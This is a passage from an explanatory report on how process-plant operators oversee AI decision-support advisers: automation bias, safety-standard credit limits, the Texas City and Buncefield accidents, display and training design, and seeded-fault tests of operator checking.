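Multiplying 0.068 by 0.01, as if the two were independent, gives 0.00068. The true figure is about eight times as high. With the relief system included, using the true figure raises the estimated yearly chance of an accident from about 0.7 to 5.3 in a million. By the fuel-tank benchmark, that moves the reactor's risk from broadly acceptable to a level the company has to justify.

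Most of that increase comes from the alarm depending on the trip's sensor, since the operator and trip would then fail together about as often without an adviser. The adviser makes a large difference when the alarm is separate, as in the earlier example, where a coolant-flow alarm sounds while the temperature reads normal. An unaided operator would probably respond to that alarm. When the adviser recommends "continue", the operator follows the wrong advice 60% of the time and fails in one tenth of the remaining cases, for a total failure rate of 64%. The table shows the chance that operator and trip fail together in each arrangement.

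| What the trip's temperature sensor also feeds | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| The adviser, but not the alarm | 0.0010 | 0.0035 |
| The adviser and the alarm | 0.0055 | 0.0053 |

In the middle row, the adviser still lowers the operator's average failure probability from 0.1 to about 0.07. But the operator now tends to fail when the trip does, so the reactor is more than three times as likely to lose both protections at once. The adviser would still look successful in a trial that measured only the operators' average performance.

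The practical remedy is to give the decision-support system its own temperature sensor, or to give the operator an alarm and a reading that can reveal sensor drift. A second sensor of the same type in the same pipe only partly solves the problem, because the same residue could foul both.

### What a company may claim for an operator's response

The international standard IEC 61511 governs automatic trips in the process industries and limits what a company can claim for protections in its ordinary control system. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, explains these limits in a 2025 podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis.

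A protection that runs through the ordinary control system, as most process alarms do, can count for a risk reduction of at most ten, which means a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, sets the same limit for alarms. To claim a larger reduction, a company must design the alarm to at least safety integrity level 1, the lowest grade for automatic trips, and the whole function, including the operator's action, must fail less than one time in ten.

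This is why the adviser's improvement may earn no credit. A company that measured 0.068 in a simulator would still have to enter 0.1 for an alarm in its ordinary control system. The 0.068 also leaves out equipment failures, although *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* counts the reliability of the alarm system among the main factors in the layer's rating. If the alarm failed to sound in 4% of emergencies, and the operator then did nothing, the layer would fail about 10.5% of the time, which is too often to justify even the 0.1.

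Under the limit, a company gets no credit for a figure below 0.1, but if wrong advice raises the figure to 0.124, the company can no longer honestly claim 0.1.

Many companies count protection only in whole factors of ten, called credits. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for assessing whether an alarm response deserves one credit, based on the time the operator needs to decide and act and on other influences on performance. The tool can indicate that more than one credit might be possible, but two credits are beyond its scope. An adviser could help a company earn the first credit by shortening the decision enough to fit within the 12 minutes. *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010) lists what makes a response complex, including the number of similar options, the number of parallel tasks and the need for judgement or calculation. Good advice reduces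 the need for judgement, but checking it adds a task.

#### Software that assists the operator

The guidance closest to decision support comes from the Process Safety Leadership Group. The group considers software that helps operators schedule transfers between tanks, and systems that check for stuck gauges. It calls them useful but does not accept them as a protection layer, because companies don't design or manage them to IEC 61511 and they typically rely on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. At most, they can support the reliability that the company claims for that operator.

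The group also warns analysts to look for situations in which the operator has come to rely on the "assist" function to know when to act, because the claimed reliability may then be unrealistic. This warning fits automation bias well. Both reasons apply to the reactor adviser, although the guidance concerns fuel depots and predates today's AI advisers.

For an ordinary control system, the group accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, even if the site's own record looks better. One reason is that companies may make small changes to such systems without the strict review they would give a trip system. A decision-support system that its vendor regularly retrains has the same weakness, since its record may come from an earlier version.

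#### Counting the same thing twice

IEC 61511 also limits how many times the control system can appear in one accident scenario. If a control failure causes the emergency, the company may count one protection that runs through the same system. If something else causes it, such as a broken pump, the company may count two. Kenexis gives the example of a furnace in which a control loop fails, an alarm prompts the operator and an automatic function turns down the flame. Because all three run through the control system, the company may count either the alarm or the automatic function, but not both.

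If a coolant pump failed, the company could count both the operator's alarm response and an automatic function that stops the reactor's feed, provided the two used separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves. According to Marszal, fault-tree analysis, which traces how combinations of component failures lead to an accident, supports a total risk reduction factor of 100, but not 1,000, when the two share only the central processor. A backup processor does not change this, because it takes over only if the system detects that the first has failed.

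An operator also cannot count as protection against their own mistake. The Process Safety Leadership Group would let an operator's response to an independent alarm count after a gauge fails, but perhaps not after the same operator has forgotten to stop the transfer. This matters if the advice itself can start an emergency. Suppose a later version of the reactor adviser also suggested feed rates, and its suggestion was dangerously high in one batch in 1,000. With 200 batches a year and operators following 60% of the bad suggestions, the adviser would cause

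200 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.12 emergencies per year

That is more than the 0.1 from cooling failures, and the operator might earn no credit for stopping them. The new version could make the reactor much more dangerous even if its emergency advice were perfect.

#### Whether the limits are fair

The middle row of the shared-sensor table is a strong argument for the limit. The average improvement there is real, but claiming credit for it would hide a threefold increase in joint failures. A company can still install the adviser for the safety it adds, but it can't use that improvement to justify a weaker trip or a smaller relief valve. It could reasonably complain that these rules discourage it from buying a good adviser, since it would pay for the software and the testing and still enter the same 0.1.

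### Texas City: a falling reading on a filling tower

Two accidents in 2005 show what can happen to people's checks when the readings behind them are wrong. Neither involved AI.

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. The tower overflowed, and liquid escaped from a vent stack, forming a cloud that exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The level transmitter measured only the bottom of the tower and was miscalibrated for the liquid inside.

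| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The control-room operator believed the level reading on his screen because he expected the level to fall as the tower heated up. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded, but worn parts had jammed its switch. When he heard no alarm, he took that as confirmation that the level had dropped. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. CSB concluded that he had no working and accurate measure of the level.

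He did have indirect evidence in the pressure, which rose at 12:41 p.m. because the liquid was squeezing the gas above it. The crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier startups, and vented the gas. The reactor's pressure gauge could fail as a check in the same way if operators were used to harmless pressure rises.

The flow readings were another clue. Earlier that morning, the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was wrong, since probably nothing was leaving, but the imbalance should still have been alarming. The two figures appeared on different screens, and the control system did not compare them. Software that did so could have warned the crew hours before the explosion, whereas an advisory system that relied on the level transmitter would have confirmed the operator's judgment. The operator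 was also probably tired, after working 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

Nothing shut off the feed automatically at a high level, so protection depended on the instruments and the crew. An earlier safety review had cited the level transmitter and its alarm as reasons overfilling was not a credible danger. Yet BP had not listed them as safety-critical, and the CSB found no record of maintenance on the transmitter in the previous five years. A layer-of-protection analysis based on that review would have given credit for instruments that did not work.

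### Buncefield: three alarms on one gauge

On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank was filling with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. Its gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., so the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling, according to *Buncefield*, the account by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major accident hazards. The tank overflowed about two and a half hours later, and the vapour exploded soon after 6 a.m., injuring more than 40 people. The regulators secured convictions against five companies, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

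The control room had three high-level alarms for the tank, but all of them took their reading from the stuck gauge, so none could sound. An analyst who gave each alarm a 0.1 probability of failure and multiplied the three would have underestimated the risk, at one in a thousand, because a single fault could disable them all. The staff were used to relying on the alarms, so they had no prompt to look at the tank. Its display was also at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen.

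A separate switch should have closed the valves automatically at a still higher level. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractor that installed it thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and left it off. Although the switch was wired independently of the gauge, it was already useless when the gauge stuck.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times in just over three months, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it and letting it settle, and did not always log the fault. Not every sticking was dangerous, but a company may claim a rate of one dangerous failure in 11 years for an ordinary control system, and the gauge stuck far more often than that. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. As at Texas City, a simple comparison of two kinds of reading might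 have alerted the crew.

The COMAH Competent Authority describes how the unreliable gauge made the site depend more on the switch, while the switch was so often out of action that the site depended more on the gauge. Managers did not examine the two together. The same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, a connection that a wiring diagram would not show. The reactor's temperature sensor and pressure gauge would be connected in a similar way if one technician calibrated both from the same outdated data sheets.

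## Designing the display, the procedure and the training

Good experimental evidence supports having operators form a judgement before they see the advice, and training them with an aid that sometimes fails. Explanations are less dependable because they tend to make people accept advice more often, whether or not it is right. Every check also takes time. In the reactor example, a proper check leaves four of the 12 minutes, and responding to one more alarm can use them up. A company therefore has to decide which checks it can expect a person to make and which protection to leave to an automatic trip.

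### What the adviser may recommend

A wrong "quench" recommendation from the reactor adviser ruins a batch, while a wrong "continue" during a cooling failure can destroy the reactor. The simplest restriction is to forbid "continue" while any cooling alarm is active. The adviser could then recommend an intervention or display "no advice", and the operator would never have to overrule a "continue" during a cooling alarm.

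A broader rule makes the adviser decline whenever it has poor grounds for advice. This would apply if two readings contradict each other, a sensor has stopped updating, or the plant is running in a way nobody has tested, such as with a new raw material. The formaldehyde system calculates how inconsistent its readings are and uses the result to choose a diagnosis. An adviser could use the same calculation to decline when two faults explain the readings about equally well.

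Declining is worthwhile even if the adviser also withholds a lot of right advice. In the earlier calculation, the advice was wrong in 5% of cooling failures and the operator failed 6.8% of the time. Suppose the new rule withholds four-fifths of the wrong advice, along with right advice in 10% of cooling failures. The operator then sees wrong advice in 1% of cooling failures, right advice in 85% and none in 14%. If operators without advice fail one time in ten, the total is

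0.01 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.054

The rule could withhold right advice in a third of all cooling failures before it stopped being an improvement.

This assumes that operators who are used to advice cope without it as well as people who never had it, but the operators who are used to it probably do a little worse. In simulated process control, people who suddenly lose an aid slow down and make more mistakes, although a wrong diagnosis from the aid harms their accuracy much more than losing it does.

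Operators may also take a blank screen to mean that nothing is wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that, among students who had never seen their diagnostic aid miss a fault, 80% overlooked the first one it failed to report. When a system withholds advice, it should therefore sound a tone and show the reason, such as "No advice: coolant flow and temperature disagree".

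The log of refusals shows whether the rule works. The rule is probably not working if the adviser never declines to give advice, even while technicians are recalibrating its sensors. If it declines at most alarms, operators will stop looking at it.

### What the screen should show

The display should show the independent pressure reading beside the recommendation, with its normal range and a note that the adviser does not use it. The students in the life-support experiments skipped more checks when checking took extra steps, so a reading two screens away is a poor safeguard.

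A designer might instead show the adviser's own intermediate results, which look like independent evidence but aren't. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this kind of display on 240 people, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model gave an overall verdict on each car. Half the participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, and half, assigned independently, received written explanations. The overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

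| Addition to the display | Followed right advice, without → with | Overrode wrong advice, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% (not significant) |

Seeing the two separate verdicts made people more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but only when the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, which might have served as a warning, people decided much as they did without seeing them.

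The participants were being reasonable, because in ordinary life agreement between two sources is some evidence that they are right. Mishra and colleagues had deliberately removed that connection, and a faulty sensor can do the same in a plant. If the adviser displays a normal temperature trend and a normal heat balance, both calculated from the same drifted sensor, their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

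Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict implies about the system's reliability, though they have not tested this. On the reactor's screen, the message might read "Pressure is rising but temperature is flat. One of these readings may be wrong."

Screen layout also matters. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, Amazu and colleagues saw a participant press the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. Several others did not immediately notice that the AI system had made a suggestion. A company can fix such faults cheaply if it tests the screen with its own operators before putting it into use.

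#### Whether explanations help

In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points because people accepted more of the advice, and most of it was right. The explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. Overriding the advice was a poor strategy in this task, since people rejected right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

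Whether more acceptance is good depends on how often the advice is wrong and what each mistake costs. The figures for the separate verdicts show how much this matters. That display gained 4.9 percentage points when the advice was right and lost 6.1 when it was wrong. If following wrong advice costs k times as much as rejecting right advice, the display does more harm than good once the share of wrong advice exceeds

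4.9 / (4.9 + 6.1k)

If wrongly rejecting advice and wrongly accepting it lead to equal losses, the limit is about 45%. During an alarm, wrongly rejecting advice to continue loses a batch, while wrongly accepting it can lose the reactor. If the second loss is ten times the first, the limit falls to 7%, and at 100 times it is below 1%. A display could therefore raise average accuracy and still be dangerous during an alarm.

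Other evidence gives little reason to rely on explanations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that wrong suggestions led people into errors whether the suggestions appeared as labels alone, written reasoning or highlighted text. A medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

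Showing reasons against the advice looks more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments in which explaining why a prediction might be wrong reduced over-reliance, compared with explaining only why it might be right. Under "continue", the reactor's screen could add "Wrong if the temperature sensor reads low; in that case pressure will be rising." The operator would then know to check the pressure. Operators would soon stop reading the line if it were always there, so it should appear only during an alarm.

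#### Stated uncertainty

Evidence on confidence ratings is mixed. In an experiment on meal choices, described below, a message giving the system's confidence when that confidence was low made no significant difference. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a better result from a trial with 72 physicians. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a confidence rating and a traffic light based on assessments by three language models from other families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

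The trial does not separate the effect of the general figure from that of the traffic light. In the trial, three different models could each assess a complete written case, an advantage the light might lack in a plant. If three models all read the same drifted sensor, they will probably all show green. A confidence rating for the reactor adviser should therefore take account of the pressure gauge, or turn amber when it can't.

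A drill can show whether the display works. If operators open the pressure reading but cannot say a moment later what it was, they are looking without taking it in, as some students did in the life-support experiments.

### Whether the operator or the adviser goes first

A cognitive forcing function is a measure that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions on 199 online participants. For each picture of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI system misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

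Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. These three versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
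| Right ingredient, advice wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of right answers when the advice was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on the same pictures. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse when the advice was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those pictures fell from roughly 72% to 67%. For the reactor, that would mean more operators hesitating over a correct recommendation to quench.

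Participants also rated the forced versions as more complex. When the advice was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance. If a company imposes a pause on every routine recommendation, its operators will learn to click through it. Restricting forced reflection to alarms adds extra work only where wrong advice is most likely and most dangerous.

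People can over-rely on advice even after making their own judgment first, as the pathologists described earlier did when they abandoned 38 right answers. But showing advice too early is also risky. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that appeared while physicians were still gathering information, and reports signs of over-reliance.

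Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI system's suggestions until operators ask for them, and encouraging operators to ask only when they cannot resolve the problem alone. The second recommendation goes too far, since an operator who is confidently wrong will not ask. It would also lose some of the speed gained from the AI system in their experiments, because part of that gain came from early warnings.

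A better arrangement separates the warning from the recommendation. The reactor adviser would immediately show that the readings conflict and list the gauges to check. It would show its recommended action once the operator had entered a judgement, or after five minutes if they had not. Urgent advice to quench could skip the delay, because an unnecessary quench would lose only a batch.

The log can show when operators have begun to follow the procedure without thinking. They may enter the same judgement every time, or enter it before they have had time to read a gauge.

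### The time budget

The following estimates for the reactor are invented, like its other figures, and assume that the operator has nothing else to do.

| Step | Minutes | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Read the advice | 1 | 2 |
| Check two independent readings | 3 | 5 |
| Decide | 1 | 6 |
| Act | 2 | 8 |
| Spare | 4 | 12 |

Checking the readings takes an operator eight minutes whether it is done before or after seeing the advice, so judging first adds almost no time if the operator was going to check anyway. Phoning a manager for permission could easily take three of the four spare minutes.

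If a second alarm sounds and takes a minute to notice, a minute to understand and two minutes to act on, the total reaches 12 minutes and no margin is left. The operator could set it aside, but only after finding out that it matters less than the first. Participants in the formaldehyde experiments did not ignore the lesser alarms even when told to.

Averages hide part of the problem, because people differ and so do emergencies. Assume that the total time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. With an average of eight minutes, the operator overruns the 12 minutes about 5.5% of the time. With a second alarm and an average of 12, the operator overruns half the time. If p is the share of cooling failures that bring such an alarm, the chance of being too late is

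0.5p + 0.055(1 − p)

This passes 0.1 when p is only about 10%. Beyond that point, lateness alone makes the operator less reliable than the 0.1 in the risk calculation, even if no one follows wrong advice. A second alarm is likely because one cooling failure can disturb flow, temperature and pressure together.

#### Realistic alarm loads

EEMUA's guide to alarm systems treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running, and up to ten in the first ten minutes after an upset as manageable. The second figure is too high for this reactor, because ten other alarms at 30 seconds each would take an operator five minutes, and the time budget has only four to spare. A plant can therefore meet general alarm guidance and still leave operators too little time for a particular check.

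An explosion at Texaco's Pembroke refinery in 1994 injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. According to Control Global's *Automation, Operators and the bottom line*, investigators partly blamed control-room displays that did not help the operator and too many badly prioritised alarms.

The company should build its time budget from the alarms that sounded during real upsets and include the adviser's own messages. An adviser that adds three alerts to every disturbance may take up more time than it saves. If operators start acknowledging alarms in batches without opening the related displays, the load is already too high.

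#### When to use a trip

If the operator can't complete the check in the available time under a realistic alarm load, the company should rely on an automatic trip instead of the operator. The same applies if the operator has no independent reading, because more time wouldn't help. A trip also suits cases where the right response is always the same. For example, if low coolant flow and rising pressure always call for a quench, asking a person to confirm it only adds delay.

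A trip that acted on a single unreliable gauge might ruin a good batch every year to catch one real cooling failure a decade, and managers might then be tempted to disable it. Requiring two of three gauges to agree reduces false trips but costs more to install and maintain.

The company can also automate only the step that is easy to reverse. A separate system could stop the feed as soon as coolant flow drops and leave the decision to quench with the operator. The ingredient already in the vessel would keep reacting, but no more would build up, which may give the operator a few extra minutes. A chemist would have to calculate the extra time for each recipe.

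### Training with an adviser that fails

Letting people see an aid fail has more effect than telling them it can. In an experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, some trainees in the simulated life-support task received wrong diagnoses during practice, while the others only heard that the aid might make mistakes. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always completely. These trainees did not watch the system any more closely while the aid reported no fault.

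Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse, training two groups of engineering students with an aid that missed two of ten faults for one group and reported all ten for the other. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Error in the test | Had only heard of failures | Had seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
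| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

People who had seen the aid miss faults learned to watch for missed faults, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. With only 23 students, the percentages are rough, but the two experiments agree. Operators seem to learn which function of the aid is unreliable and keep trusting its other functions.

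The second row shows that one missed fault during the test brought the untrained students almost level with the trained ones. Plant operators would learn the same lesson from experience, but the first missed cooling failure might destroy the reactor.

Training for the reactor adviser should therefore include every way it can fail. In one drill the adviser would show nothing while the cooling failed, in another it would recommend "continue" because of a drifted sensor, and in a third it would recommend quenching a batch that was reacting normally. Most drills should still contain good advice, or operators will learn to ignore the adviser altogether.

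In the second life-support experiment, seeing the aid fail once early on made students far less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that students who saw the failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, without taking significantly longer.

How long the benefit lasts is unknown. Among students who saw an early failure, none of the 22 who then saw five correct diagnoses followed the wrong one at the end, compared with two of the 22 who saw 20 correct diagnoses. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely on one drill for years. Amazu and colleagues advise retraining operators after every update, especially if the terms on the screen change.

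#### What classroom teaching achieves

The evidence conflicts on whether training reduces automation bias. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which people who had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. Both can be true if training reduces the errors without eliminating them.

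A recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, supports that reading. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. On six written cases, physicians who received sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained serious errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped, but it does show that wrong advice still lowered their scores. A company should expect less protection from giving its operators a one-hour module on AI.

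### Practice without the adviser

Operators can reject wrong advice only if they can still diagnose the process without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation that rarely fails gives people little practice in the skills they need when it does fail. She concluded, as quoted in Control Global, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

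In the reactor example, the adviser takes away operators' practice in everyday diagnosis, such as working out why the temperature has drifted by two degrees. Operators get hardly any practice with real cooling failures anyway. If five crews share the shifts, each will meet one about every 50 years. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how a fluent recommendation reduces the effort people put into forming an alternative explanation. Operators who stop making that effort over small disturbances will be out of practice when a large one occurs.

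The students who used the most automated aid in the life-support experiment did not improve at manual control, which is some direct evidence. But the experiment covered only hours, so it shows more clearly that they failed to gain skill than that they lost it.

A company can preserve the crew's skill at diagnosing problems without the adviser in two ways. It can run simulator drills with the adviser switched off, including drills for full cooling failures, and it can switch the adviser off on some ordinary shifts when the process is stable and the other protections are working. The second is cheaper, but the crew loses the adviser's help for those hours, so it suits only small disturbances. Having the crew make its own diagnosis before seeing the adviser's also provides a little practice at every alarm. If the crew's unaided diagnoses become slower or less accurate from one year to the next,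 it is not getting enough practice.

### Authority to shut down

All of this is wasted if the operator is afraid to quench. Let B be what a needless quench would cost the operator personally, in blame or lost bonus, and L what the operator would lose by failing to quench when it was necessary. An operator who weighs only these will quench when the probability of a real cooling failure exceeds

B / (B + L)

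If L is 99 times B, the operator will act on a 1% chance. If managers treat a ruined batch so severely that L is only four times B, the operator will wait until the chance is above 20%. In the reactor, an operator who sees a low-flow alarm, a normal temperature and a recommendation to continue could easily estimate a chance between those two figures.

The adviser and the trip both make waiting more attractive. An operator who wrongly follows the adviser can blame the software, but one who wrongly overrides it cannot. The trip will also prevent harm in most cases where an operator waits too long, so the hesitation usually goes unpunished and may go unnoticed.

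Making people accountable can reduce automation bias, depending on what they are accountable for. *Check the box!* reports this effect in flight simulations when people were accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions. In a plant, accountability for output could have the opposite effect, because it gives operators a reason to accept every recommendation to continue.

A legal right to shut down, like the one American rules are due to give some operators in 2027, removes the need for permission but not the fear of blame. A written rule can also reduce that fear. For the reactor, it might require the operator to quench if the advice and an independent reading still disagree at the seventh minute, which leaves enough time to act and a small margin. An operator who quenches is then following the procedure, and only a decision to wait has to be explained.

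The company will lose some good batches this way and should budget for them. Managers should review each needless quench to find out what misled the operator, and should pay any production bonus as if the batch had succeeded. Years of conflicting readings with no needless quenches would be a bad sign, because operators who act under uncertainty are sometimes wrong.

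## Testing whether oversight works

A company can test whether its operators catch wrong advice by planting errors in a simulator's advice and counting how many the operators follow. If they reject 29 independent planted errors in a row, the company can be 95% confident that they follow such errors less than 10% of the time. Plant records can't replace this test because they contain too few cooling failures. After the test, the company can use records from normal operation to detect changes in the advice or the operators' habits.

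### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways auditors could examine oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that operators have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. In an empirical test, operators work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect and override its errors. Checklists are cheap, but a site could pass one and still have operators who follow an incorrect recommendation to continue. Empirical tests cost far more and need people trained to run them, and their results may not apply to other sites.

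Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result, but for a hazardous plant it makes more sense to choose the method according to what is being checked. An inspector can see whether the stop button works, but only a test can show whether an operator recognises that a sensor has drifted. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Requiring the company to set a pass mark before the test prevents this.

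*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommends explicit tests of reviewing power. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets the most demanding standard, judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Nobody can measure that reduction directly at a single reactor with an estimated accident rate of one in a million years. A simulator test measures an earlier step, whether operators notice the error and act in time.

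Some industries already test people in comparable ways. In the United States, 10 CFR 55.59 requires licensed nuclear operators to pass an operating test every year. Examiners normally run part of it in a simulator, and the simulated events include failed instruments. At airports, threat image projection software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Both test vigilance rather than resistance to wrong advice. The flight-simulator and life-support experiments described earlier gave people wrong advice on purpose, but the participants were mostly students using an invented system, so a company would have to adapt the method to its own crew.

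### A test procedure

A seeded fault is an error that the company deliberately puts into the advice in a simulator to see whether operators catch it. For the reactor adviser, the company could run this test as follows.

1. List the ways the advice could go wrong, starting from the plant's own records of drifted sensors, stuck gauges and stale data. Run the real adviser on simulated versions of these faults and collect its mistakes, which make better test material than invented ones.
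2. Keep only the faults that an operator could detect. At least one independent reading must contradict the advice early enough to act on it.
3. Write down the right response to each fault, the number of trials and the pass mark.
4. Mix wrong and missing advice into a much larger number of runs with sound advice, perhaps one in ten. Some of the sound runs must also contain cooling failures, or the alarm itself will give the fault away.
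5. Use the site's own operators, on the screens they use at work, with a realistic number of other alarms. Hold some sessions during the night shift.
6. After each run, ask what the independent readings showed, before revealing whether the advice was right.
7. Have someone other than the vendor or the project's managers score the results.

The faults used in a test must not be too obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made an automatic check fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, and remained highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. For the reactor, a recommendation to continue while the temperature is normal but the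 pressure is slowly rising would be a fairer test than one made while every alarm sounds. An operator's stated confidence should not count towards the result.

Even good seeded faults may overstate how well operators catch real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which studied a language model reviewing another model's drafts, warns that planted defects can inflate detection rates. The researchers meant to compare planted defects with natural errors, but the drafting model made no natural errors in 140 documents. The paper also mentions the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss things they rarely encounter. One fault in ten runs is far more frequent than a real cooling failure, so a company should treat its measured catch rate as a best case.

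The pass mark should come from the company's risk calculation. If that calculation assumes that operators follow no more than 20% of wrong advice, the test results have to support that limit. A company that picks the figure after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one its operators have already met.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission errors | Share of wrong recommendations that operators followed | Letting the reaction run on a false "continue" |
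| Omission errors | Share of missing warnings after which operators failed to act in time | Overlooking a falling coolant flow while the adviser shows nothing |
| Correct overrides | Share of wrong recommendations that operators replaced with the right action in time | Quenching despite "continue" |
| Needless overrides | Share of right recommendations that operators rejected | Refusing a correct "quench" |
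| Independent checks | Share of alarms after which the operator opened an independent reading and could report it | Stating the pressure correctly |
| Time to act | Minutes from the first alarm to the completed action | Finishing the quench after eight minutes |

Commission errors and correct overrides need not add up to 100%, because an operator may reject wrong advice and then do the wrong thing or act too late. The company should also count needless overrides of "quench" separately from those of "continue", because needlessly overriding "quench" can destroy the reactor, while needlessly overriding "continue" ruins a batch.

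The formaldehyde-plant researchers Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues show in *Managing the unexpected* (2025) how to take such measures from a simulator's log. They timed participants from the moment the fault began and ranked outcomes on a five-level scale, from safe to an imploded tank or overheated reactor. In the nitrogen scenario, they recorded an error for anyone who never switched to the backup supply. A company should also record failures to act, because an average time that leaves out people who never acted makes performance look better than it was.

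Amazu and colleagues also scored accuracy against the range in the written procedure. This avoids the problem, described earlier, of scoring people against the system's own recommendation. But they measured distance from the middle of the range, so participants lost marks for choosing an acceptable value near the edge. In a safety test, any value that keeps the plant safe should pass.

#### Why the override rate is not enough

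Companies can easily count how often operators reject advice, but the figure mixes the quality of the advice with the quality of the checking. Let w be the share of advice that is wrong, c the share of wrong advice that operators reject, and n the share of right advice that they reject. Then

override rate = w × c + (1 − w) × n

Suppose the adviser is wrong once in 100 recommendations. A crew that checks everything and rejects only the wrong advice has an override rate of 1%. A crew that rejects one recommendation in 100 at random also has an override rate of 1%, but it catches only one error in 100.

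*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. The two crews above would both pass that comparison. The paper also claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its output. That is true over a long enough period, but if the adviser is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, a log of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no error to reject.

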